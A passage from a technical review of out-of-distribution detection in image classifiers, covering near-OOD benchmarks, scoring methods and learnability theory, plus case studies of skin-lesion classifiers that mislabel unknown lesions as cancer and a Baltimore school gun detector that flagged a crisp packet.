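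At a distance of one step, a single network's maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. The AUROC rose with distance, except that plants and fungi were harder to reject than distant animals. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants look familiar to the network because they often appear in the background of the training photographs. They call the main pattern the "familiarity trap", because a new species with a close relative in the training data tends to receive that relative's label with high confidence. In transfer learning, though, similarity to the old categories helps.

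The same experiments help separate the effect of more categories from the effect of more images. When Dietterich and Guyer added 80 categories to a CIFAR-100 network, they also added images of those categories. Lang and colleagues instead changed how detailed the labels were, training networks to name the species, genus, family or order. Networks trained on species were the best at rejecting new birds, even those from a different order. Finer distinctions therefore seem to produce more useful features even without more images.

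ImageNet has no equally simple measure of distance, so benchmarks use collections of different difficulty. Zhang and colleagues put two datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, in the near-OOD group. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the full ImageNet database, which is much larger than the usual 1,000-category version. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO as having 5,879 images in 64 categories, with each image checked by hand for objects from the training categories. The far-OOD group includes nature photographs from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and found a large performance gap between the two groups, but no method was best on every dataset. The maximum softmax probability's AUROC of 0.76 on the near group is therefore a reasonable reference point, though not the best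 result.

Recent near-OOD results come partly from models trained on images and captions from the web. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, a paper from March 2026, describes a method that compares an image with the names of the familiar categories and with a selection of other texts. It reports the following results:

| Familiar categories | Near-OOD test | AUROC | FPR@95 | Far-OOD test | AUROC | FPR@95 |
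|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO | 0.842 | 61% | Textures | 0.967 | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.842 | 60% | Handwritten digits | 1.000 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.918 | 37% | Handwritten digits | 1.000 | 0% |

These are among the strongest recent figures, though other methods may do better on NINCO. They aren't directly comparable with the 0.76, which averages NINCO with SSB-hard and comes from a network trained only on ImageNet. The difference within each row is more informative. The same method distinguishes CIFAR photographs from handwritten digits almost perfectly, but from other everyday objects much less reliably.

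### What the detectors react to

Some apparent failures come from test images that are labeled as new but contain an object from a training category. A detector that accepts such an image is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, found that many detectors work better than earlier results suggested once these images are removed. It also found that many combinations of detector and network fail even simple checks, so a method that works with one classifier may not work with another.

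In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) tried to build a test in which only the categories are new. They took images from the full ImageNet database so that the photographs would have the same origin as the training images. They removed every category above or below a training category in the hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed categories that people cannot tell apart from a training category in photographs, such as violas, which look like violins, and aqualungs, because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver wearing it. After about 20 hours of selecting categories by hand and 6 hours of checking images, they had 31,807 images in 637 categories.

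They compared the ImageNet-OOD images with ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar categories. They used a separate network, trained without labels, to divide both collections into 100 groups by distance from the nearest ordinary ImageNet photograph. At similar distances, the newer detectors reacted more strongly to the renditions than to the new categories. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the network's answer unchanged and lowered its probability only from 1.00 to 0.98, but the image's rank among the ImageNet-OOD images dropped by about 39 percentage points under two of the newer detectors.

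Two images at equal distance in one network's features may not be equally hard for another network, so the matched comparison isn't conclusive. But across nine detectors and 13 network designs, the newer methods also improved very little on the maximum softmax probability when tested on ImageNet-OOD. Their sensitivity to changes in style probably explains some of their advantage on older benchmarks.

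Li and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 show a similar pattern. The table gives the FPR@95 of two scores. FPR@95 is the share of images from new categories that are accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of images from known categories.

| New images | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77% | 80% |
| iNaturalist | 70% | 70% |
| Textures | 66% | 54% |

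Switching to the maximum logit helps a good deal with textures but slightly hurts on ImageNet-OOD, which complicates the early claim that it is the better choice for large datasets.

ImageNet-OOD excludes all living things to avoid ambiguous labels such as "herbivore", so it cannot show whether a network would detect a new breed of dog. Lang and colleagues' birds and insects are a better test of that.

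The best score also depends on the network's training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared convolutional networks, which they trained from scratch, with a pretrained vision transformer, which they fine-tuned. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches. The familiar data were CIFAR and TinyImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet categories. For catching errors on familiar categories, scores based on probabilities did best with both kinds of network. Under stronger shifts, scores based on the geometry of the features did best with the convolutional networks, while other methods, including one based on gradients, did best with the transformers. They conclude that the learned features largely determine how well detection works. Since their comparison varies the design and the pretraining together, it doesn't show which of the two caused the difference.

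### Do better classifiers reject better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether a good closed-set classifier is all one needs. They found that networks more accurate on their training categories were also better at rejecting unknown ones, although one might expect such networks to have specialised and to do worse on anything else. On small benchmarks, accuracy on the known categories and AUROC for rejecting unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. That figure pools datasets of very different difficulty, and an easy dataset tends to produce high values of both.

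Their ImageNet comparison avoids this problem by keeping the familiar data fixed. They chose 1,000 new categories that resemble the familiar ones and another 1,000 that do not, and tested networks of several designs. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar categories and 0.63 for the dissimilar ones. Among ResNets of different sizes, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

Vaze and colleagues then improved a simple classifier by training it for longer, altering the training images in more varied ways and using other standard techniques. With the maximum logit as its score, the classifier matched or beat specialised methods and achieved the best results to date on four of six small benchmarks. Much of the apparent progress in open-set methods may therefore have come from comparing them with poorly trained baselines.

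Their explanation relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is correct on 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8. With unlimited data, minimising the cross-entropy loss produces a calibrated classifier. A more accurate network should be closer to this ideal, so its low confidence should be a better sign that its answer is wrong. But calibration only concerns images from the familiar categories. A network could be perfectly calibrated on huskies and malamutes and still, when shown a new breed, give a probability of 0.98 to one of those two.

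Li and colleagues take this objection much further. They argue that a confidence score answers a different question from the one a detector needs to answer. It measures how sure the network is about which familiar label to assign, whereas a detector has to decide whether any familiar label applies. The two can come apart in either direction:

- Familiar images can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain several labelled objects, and networks are less certain about these. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.
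- New images can look clear-cut. On photographs of striped textures, the scores based on logits did about as well as guessing.

Across three sets of new images, 14 models using the maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of new images on average at the 95% threshold. With the other scores based on logits, they also accepted more than 60% on average. These averages include textures and iNaturalist, which are not the hardest cases.

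A better score might recover information that is present in the features. To see how much it could recover, Li and colleagues took the features of two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from new ones, with each image labeled as familiar or new. No real detector could have this training data. Even so, on held-out images, the classifier did not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD.

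The test shows that knowing what the new images look like is not enough for a linear classifier to separate them fully from familiar ones. Their claim that the remaining error is irreducible, and that no method based on the features could remove it, is too strong. A linear classifier can only divide the features with a flat boundary, so it would miss a cluster of new images surrounded by familiar ones. Earlier layers may also hold information that the last layer has lost.

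A second experiment explains why ordinary detectors do worse than that classifier. Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using only some of the directions in which the features vary, choosing the number that worked best on the new images. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images worse. The features often contain useful information, but engineers cannot tell which directions contain it until they know what kind of new image to expect.

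The two papers' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues also tested 54 models and found that higher ImageNet accuracy generally goes with better detection. Above about 75% accuracy, the relationship weakened and the pretraining data mattered more. The best models had been pretrained on the full ImageNet database, which includes the images in ImageNet-OOD. Vaze and colleagues similarly noticed that a vision transformer pretrained on some of the supposedly unseen categories departed from their trend.

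A high correlation between accuracy and AUROC also doesn't determine how good detection will become. If every gain in accuracy raised the AUROC by the same small amount, the correlation would be perfect even if the best network still missed half of the new images. The main question is whether detection keeps improving for categories close to those the network was trained on. Extra training data can help, but if the data include the new categories, the test no longer measures how a network handles unfamiliar ones.

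Lang and colleagues found that rejecting new categories depends on more than accuracy. They penalised features that reveal an image's broader group, such as its genus or family, so that the network would rely on details specific to each species. At a moderate setting, the AUROC for the closest new birds rose from 0.680 to 0.699 with almost no change in accuracy. Stronger penalties raised the AUROC further but reduced accuracy, and beyond some point both fell. Even the moderate setting made distant categories harder to reject. Improving accuracy is a useful general strategy, but the best features for rejecting a new sparrow species may not be the best for rejecting a mushroom.

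### Adding what the probabilities leave out

A confidence score reduces hundreds of features to one number, so combining it with a score that uses the features directly might help. Li and colleagues put the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance on the same scale and added them. This helped some models reject textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a new image has the same features as a familiar one, neither score can distinguish them.

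Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, developed a more selective combination for wrong answers given with high confidence, which they call silent failures. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features. At any given point, small changes to those features affect the top probability along only one direction, and the other 767 directions have no effect on it. Many of those 767 still separate categories, so a distance that uses them mostly repeats what the probability already measures.

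Their method, CANARY, removes the directions in which the training features vary most and looks at what remains. It measures the distance from this remainder to those of correctly classified training images in the predicted category. It then converts the distance and the top probability into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, where a low value means a more suspicious image, and combines them:

$$S = w\,\ln s_m + (1-w)\,\ln s_r$$

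Engineers choose the weight $w$ using only ordinary images from familiar categories. Shin and Kim tested five main networks on corrupted photographs, drawings and unusually difficult pictures. On the main measure, CANARY did at least as well as the maximum softmax probability in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and condition. The gains were small, with the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rising from 0.854 to 0.855 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, a weaker network.

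The results show that detecting wrong answers and rejecting new categories need different scores. On ViT-B/16, the energy had an AUROC of only 0.774 for detecting wrong answers, and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.423, worse than guessing. All the test images belonged to familiar categories, so the results do not show that CANARY can reject new ones. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a wrong answer when the image is typical of the wrong category, so it would presumably also miss a new breed with all the features of a husky.

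### Showing the network examples of the unknown

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. It adds a second term to the loss, which rewards the network for giving all categories equal probability on unrelated images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(f(x'),u)$$

Here $D_{\text{in}}$ is the familiar data, $D_{\text{out}}$ is the collection of outliers, $u$ is the equal probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count.

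Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about outliers from 597 ImageNet categories. This lowered its accuracy on altered images of the familiar categories by over 10%, and also made it less accurate on ordinary test images. It did not improve detection of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Such training can evidently also make a network unsure about new pictures of the categories it was taught, such as dogs.

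*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that outlier exposure nearly reached the maximum score on small benchmarks but struggled on large ones. Its analysis of the features suggests that the high scores came from overlap between the training outliers and the test images. For ImageNet, it is hard to find a set of outliers that covers everything a user might photograph. The overlap was more direct in the first version of OpenOOD, where some categories appeared in both the training outliers and the test images. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turns the task into ordinary classification, and they removed the shared categories in their version.

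Another way to use outliers is to give them a category of their own. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 categories, keyboards and porcupines, and added an "other" category with pictures of cups and skyscrapers. When they showed the network the remaining CIFAR-100 categories, it correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice.

A porcupine's general animal shape is enough to tell it from a cup or a skyscraper, but a hamster has that shape too. Li and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the categories' names were, and found that "other" worked for categories similar to its training examples. Names are an imperfect guide to appearance, since "mouse" means the animal in CIFAR-100 but can also mean the computer device in ordinary text. The experiment is small, and a wider range of examples would surely help. Adding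 hamsters to "other" would fix the errors on hamsters, but someone would first have to anticipate that category.

### Asking several networks

Ensembles approach the problem through disagreement. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Bayesian methods do something similar by considering many possible settings of the weights, each weighted by how well it fits the data. In both cases, one can divide the uncertainty of the averaged prediction into two parts:

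$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathcal{H}(p_\theta)\big] + \mathcal{I}(Y;\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. If two networks both give a cat and a dog equal probability, all the uncertainty is in the first term on the right, and it probably reflects an ambiguous image. If one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the average is the same but all the uncertainty is in the second term. This second kind, called epistemic uncertainty, might reveal that an image lies outside what the networks learned.

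Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grows, because more data leave fewer plausible settings of the weights. With unlimited data it would vanish, even though new categories would still exist. They illustrated this by fitting a Bayesian last layer to the features of an ImageNet network, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the known categories. As the training data grew, detection of new categories got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

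The argument works well for a last layer on top of fixed features, which is the case they tested, but it is less convincing for ensembles of whole networks. Two networks can fit aeroplanes, cats and trucks equally well even if only one has features that would distinguish a dog. Training on more pictures of cats would not reveal which is right, so the networks could go on disagreeing about dogs. Whether they do in practice depends on how varied they are.

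Lang and colleagues tested ensembles of five separate networks. For the closest new species, averaging the logits and taking the largest raised the AUROC from 0.680 to 0.701 for birds and from 0.753 to 0.780 for insects. Using disagreement among the five networks as the score gave lower AUROCs, 0.670 and 0.746. For very distant categories, disagreement worked better than the maximum logit. Networks trained on the same birds seem to make the same mistakes about a close relative and to disagree more about entirely unrelated categories.

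### Modelling the familiar images

A generative model learns how probable each image is under the training distribution, written $p(x)$. It seems natural to flag images with a low probability. The difficulty is that a detector needs to know whether an image is more likely to come from the new data than from the old. For a fixed share of new inputs, that depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x)}$$

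and the model supplies only the bottom half.

Li and colleagues give an example with single numbers instead of images. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and new values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, including −2, although a new value is very unlikely to be there. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred far to the left of 0 fits the familiar values very badly, but it correctly ranks larger numbers as more unusual. It therefore detects new values better than the perfect model does, with an AUROC of about 0.92.

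They found the same conflict with the features of a ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis distance amounts to a simple generative model that represents each category as a bell-shaped cloud. As they changed the clouds in steps from their measured shape to a sphere, the model fitted ImageNet less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

Modern image generators have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, which generates images by removing noise, after training on ImageNet. They added noise to test images and used the model's error in removing it as a sign of novelty. This worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures. The model's ability to generalise made it a poor detector. It could often reconstruct textures accurately without having trained on that collection, perhaps because similar patterns occur all over ordinary photographs.

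### What theory rules out

No list of failed remedies can show that every remedy must fail. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, address the general question with the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which asks how many examples an algorithm needs to get close to the best available rule. The work develops a 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*

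Suppose an algorithm $A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ familiar examples and returns a classifier that can also answer "unknown". Let $R_D(h)$ be the average error of classifier $h$ in situation $D$, which specifies both the familiar and the new inputs. Detection is learnable over a set of situations if some algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_h R_D(h) \le \varepsilon(n)$$

for every situation in the set, with an $\varepsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The algorithm does not have to be perfect, but it must approach the best classifier available to it whatever the new inputs turn out to be.

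Learning when to reject unknown objects can be impossible, as an example with two shops shows. Both shops train their scales to recognize fruit using the same photographs of real fruit. In the first shop, the only unknown objects are shoes, so the best rule is to accept anything that looks like an apple. In the second, customers bring in wax apples that look exactly like real ones and outnumber them nine to one, so the best rule is to reject anything that looks like an apple. Given the same photographs, an algorithm must return the same rule for both shops, so it will do badly in at least one.

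The 2022 paper proves that detection is not learnable over the set of all possible situations, apart from trivial cases. It also proves that detection is not learnable over the set of situations in which familiar and new inputs never overlap, if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension (a measure of capacity) and its members can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. Learning fails in this second case because a finite sample cannot show exactly where the familiar inputs end.

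Fang and colleagues stress that some of these conditions may not hold in practice, and they prove positive results under narrower assumptions. For example, the set of possible digital photographs of a fixed size is finite, but it is so large that this fact alone is of little practical help. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by no longer requiring a single guarantee that holds uniformly across all cases. Several of the negative results then become positive. They also provide algorithms for every case they show to be learnable.

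These theorems rule out a detector that is trained only on familiar examples and guaranteed to detect every kind of novelty. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume something about the new inputs, such as how far they lie from the familiar ones. That assumption is hardest to defend for near-OOD categories, whose images may lie among the familiar ones. The theorems don't predict how well an ImageNet network will reject a new breed of dog.

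## Skin-lesion classifiers tested on diagnoses missing from their training data

In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) held a public contest in which about a quarter of the test images showed diagnoses missing from the training data. Competitors trained their classifiers on 25,331 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying lens that cuts out reflections from the skin. These images covered eight categories. Three are cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma), and the other five are moles, actinic keratosis (a precancerous growth), benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions.

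ISIC (2019) announced that the test would include a ninth category, "none of the others", which systems "must be able to identify" although the training data contained no examples of it. Ma, Han and Liu (2026) report in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* that 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belonged to this category. These images showed scars, infections, benign growths, normal variations in skin colour, and inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis. They are near-OOD inputs because they are also skin lesions seen through the same kind of lens.

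ISIC ranked the entries by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares that an entry labels correctly in each category:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{c=1}^{9}\frac{\text{images of category } c \text{ with the correct label}}{\text{all images of category } c}$$

The unknown category therefore made up a quarter of the images but only a ninth of the score.

### Scars labelled as cancer

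Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, analysed the results from 64 teams. The best entry had a balanced accuracy of 63.6%. The median share of correct labels across all entries was 84% for moles, 78% for basal cell carcinomas and 65% for melanomas, but only 1% for unknown lesions.

The top 25 entries did somewhat better, correctly labelling 11% of the unknown lesions on average. Combalia and colleagues compare this with the one in nine that random answers would get right. That comparison slightly understates how well the entries did. They gave the "unknown" label to only 2% to 8% of the lesions in each familiar category, so lesions with that label were a little more likely than others to be unknown.

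The same 25 entries labelled 47.1% of the unknown lesions as cancer. The specific wrong label depended on the kind of lesion:

| Unknown lesion | Labelled basal cell carcinoma | Labelled melanoma | Labelled squamous cell carcinoma | Any cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scar | 44% | 8.2% | 4.8% | 57% |
| Normal variant | 13% | 31% | 8.6% | 53% |
| Inflammatory disease | 36% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 48% |
| Benign growth | 28% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 39% |
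| Infectious disease | 12% | 7.4% | 11% | 30% |

Combalia and colleagues think that colour explains much of this, because basal cell carcinomas are pink and so are most scars and inflamed patches. Errors on the familiar categories support their explanation, since the entries labelled 24% of moles without brown pigment as basal cell carcinoma, compared with 3% of pigmented moles. Normal variants include patches of extra pigment, which may be why the entries labelled so many of them "melanoma".

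All five groups are benign, so the results measure false alarms. They don't show how often a classifier would label a rare cancer as benign if that cancer was missing from its training data.

### The winning team's ninth category

Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) describe the winning entry, a large ensemble of convolutional networks, in *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*. To prepare for the unknown category, they collected 353 images from the web of healthy skin and of warts, cysts and other harmless changes, and trained the networks to put these in a ninth category. They hoped that training on such a broad mixture would lead the networks to put any lesion that did not belong to the other eight categories there too.

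They could not test this beforehand, because they did not know what the real unknown lesions would be. In the contest, the ensemble correctly labelled only 1.6% of them, according to Combalia and colleagues. (Gessert and colleagues calculate the share differently and get 0.3%.)

The score for the ninth category, "unknown", somewhat distinguished unknown lesions from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.775. But it was rarely the highest of the nine scores, so the ensemble rarely classified a lesion as unknown. A lower threshold would have caught more unknown lesions but also rejected more familiar ones.

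The web images may have looked too different from the scars and eczema in the test. As with the keyboards and porcupines, an "other" category helps mainly with things that resemble its examples. The small number of web images is probably not the whole explanation, because Gessert and colleagues weighted the loss so that rare categories counted as much as common ones.

In a second version of the contest, competitors could also use each patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion. The web images came without these details, so a network could learn that missing details meant "unknown". Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in training but fails under other conditions. The team tried to prevent this by randomly deleting a tenth of the details during training. The networks apparently learned the shortcut anyway, since the AUROC for the unknown category fell to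 0.612 and the ensemble's sensitivity to unknown lesions fell to zero.

The unknown category also explains most of the gap between the team's own tests and the official result. On held-out training images from the eight familiar categories, the ensemble had a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. Including the unknown category as a ninth, at 1.6%, lowers this average to 64.6%, close to the official 63.6%.

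### How dermatologists compared

Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 dermatologists to label test images in sets of 30, each containing about five unknown lesions. The dermatologists had all used dermoscopy regularly for at least two years, and they practised on training images first. The table shows the share of correct labels for some categories.

| Category | Dermatologists | All entries | Top three entries |
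|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Moles | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Unknown | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The best software still gave more correct labels overall, about 19 per set against 15.7 for the dermatologists. But the dermatologists were clearly better on unknown lesions, which a clinic would miss if it looked only at the total.

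The top three entries did worse on unknown lesions than the average entry. This doesn't contradict the finding that more accurate ImageNet classifiers are better at rejecting new categories, because that finding concerns how well a score ranks new images against familiar ones. A classifier can rank them fairly well and still almost never label an image "unknown", as the winning ensemble did.

The dermatologists' 26% probably understates how well they perform in practice, because they saw only photographs, which Combalia and colleagues acknowledge does not reproduce a clinical setting. However, the dermatologists had presumably seen many cases of eczema and scars during their careers, while the networks had no training images of either. The comparison is relevant to a clinic choosing between dermatologists and networks, but it doesn't show that people are better at noticing a disease that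 is new to them.

### Scores that leave the unknown lesions out

Some later papers do not test on diagnoses missing from the training data. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* uses a fifth of the 25,331 original training images as its test set, so every test image belongs to one of the eight training categories.

In *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026) drop the unknown images from the official test set and score the remaining 6,191. They report a balanced accuracy of 0.650 and compare it with the contest winner's 0.636, cautioning that the winner's score included the unknown category. This difference matters more than they suggest, because 0.636 is by ISIC's definition an average over nine categories, and the winner scored close to zero on the unknown one.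 The winner's average on the other eight is about 0.71, well above 0.650.

Even for familiar diagnoses, results on images held out from the training set can overstate a classifier's performance. Alptekin and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.914 on held-out images and 0.657 on the official test set with unknown lesions excluded. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the categories. Different photographs of the same lesion could appear in both the training and held-out sets, which may explain part of the gap.

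A score on the 6,191 images shows how well software distinguishes eight diagnoses once somebody has established that the lesion is one of them. A dermatologist who has already ruled out scars and eczema could use the software this way. The score is much less useful to a clinic that photographs every suspicious patch, because it omits many of the false alarms. One can estimate how many by multiplying the error rates of the top 25 contest entries by the number of test images in each category:

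| Lesions in the test set | Number | Labelled as cancer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers from the three trained categories | 2,467 | 1,940 |
| Lesions from the other five trained categories | 3,724 | 570 |
| Unknown lesions | 2,047 | 960 |

About 77% of the lesions labeled as cancer are cancer when the test excludes the unknown lesions, but only 56% are when it includes them. Excluding the unknown lesions therefore hides more than half of the false alarms in this test. Neither percentage carries over directly to a clinic, which will see a different mix of patients.

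Ma and colleagues keep the unknown images and label a lesion "unknown" if its highest probability is below 0.6. Their balanced accuracy of 0.754 is also not comparable with the contest scores, because it averages each category's sensitivity (the share of its lesions that the classifier finds) and specificity (the share of other lesions that it correctly excludes). A classifier that never used the label "unknown" would have 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity for that category, so it would score 0.5 there, but zero under ISIC's rule. Ma and colleagues' results for individual categories come from validation images without unknown lesions, so they do not show how many unknown lesions the threshold catches.

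A stricter option is to count every lesion outside the software's list as an error. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* does this for Model Dermatology, which covers 184 skin conditions. A longer list leaves fewer lesions outside it, and this method includes those that remain in the score. It still counts all errors equally, so a clinic would also need to know how many of the mislabeled lesions were cancers.

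Anthony and colleagues cite recent US and EU regulatory guidance on the need for machine-learning systems to handle out-of-distribution inputs. A score computed without such inputs is no evidence that a product handles them.

### When resemblance makes an input easier to detect

The pink scars suggest that unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. Anthony and colleagues challenge this assumption. Their result on red and black ink, described in the first section, comes from a study of 40 detection methods on skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of factory products. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice somebody in a black gorilla suit. Later experiments found that people notice unexpected objects more often when the objects resemble what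 they are watching.

For the skin tests, networks were trained to separate malignant from benign lesions using 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. The detectors were then tested on 2,358 photographs with ink and 8,964 with colour charts, to compare marks close to the average lesion colour with marks further from it. Detectors that use the network's internal features had an AUROC 7.1 percentage points lower on average for marks further from the lesion colour. The drop was 1.5 points for detectors that rely mainly on the network's final outputs.

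Photographs with red marks might also differ from those with black marks in other ways, such as the clinic they came from. To rule this out, the researchers recoloured the charts digitally, and most methods still did worse on dissimilar colours.

The X-ray experiment is stronger evidence because it changed what the network learned. With networks trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, small bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. The AUROC was about 6% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When the researchers darkened the heart in the images and trained new networks, the AUROC was instead about 4% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

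They suggest that this happens because familiar images already vary a lot in colour, and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions that vary a lot. Suppose black ink shifts a feature with a standard deviation of 10 by 10, and red ink shifts a feature with a standard deviation of 1 by 3. The black ink adds only (10/10)² = 1 to the squared distance, while the red ink adds (3/1)² = 9. In the skin network, directions that were more sensitive to the colour of the marks also tended to vary more, with a correlation of 0.47. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors. Randomly changing the colours of the training images worked less reliably, and the strongest version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

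Missing these marks can affect patients, because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

The study is good evidence that no single scale of similarity determines how hard an input is to detect. But it measures how closely a mark's colour matches the lesion's, and a photograph with red ink is not necessarily closer to the training data as a whole than one with black ink. The marks were also on kinds of lesion that were in the training data, whereas a pink scar has a diagnosis that was not, and the lesion itself resembles a basal cell carcinoma.

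The experiments on factory products are closer to a test of new categories, because the researchers treated ink on the products as a new kind of defect. On metal nuts, a detector based on the distance to the nearest training images had an AUROC of 0.71 for ink similar in colour to the nut and 0.37, which is worse than guessing, for ink of a dissimilar colour. Only 16 nuts had ink, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

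## School cameras that report guns

A gun detector for schools must find guns and ignore everything else that passes a camera, and no set of training examples can fully cover everything else. On 20 October 2025, software from the company Omnilert reported a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, police officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, then handcuffed and searched him and found a crisp packet.

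The software searches images from a school's existing cameras for people and the objects around them. The district introduced it in 2023 and had equipped every school by spring 2024, using more than 7,000 cameras, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). When the software reported a gun at Kenwood, Omnilert's staff looked at the image first and forwarded it. Trained staff in the district's safety department validate or cancel each alert and are supposed to call the police only if they validate it.

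### From an alert to a police search

The district published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

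At 7:04 the classifier reported a gun that wasn't there, and Omnilert's staff mistakenly approved the image. The district's reviewers corrected both errors within two minutes, so the police search resulted from what people did after the correction.

In a November 2025 report quoted by The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The Inspector General wrote that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police.

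Four students who were there sued the district, the police and Omnilert on 17 November 2026. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, they allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the responding officers had the picture of Allen with the crisps but did not look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

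How the district distributed alerts made these mistakes easier to make. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. According to the complaint, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert, before the district's own staff had checked it. The district says it notifies principals for awareness only, but any recipient who missed the second message could act on the first. By the time officers arrived, a request for review had become a report of a person with a weapon.

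The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, replace text messages with Omnilert's app, and train senior staff and police twice a year. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but they could not confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records.

### A crisp packet or a hand

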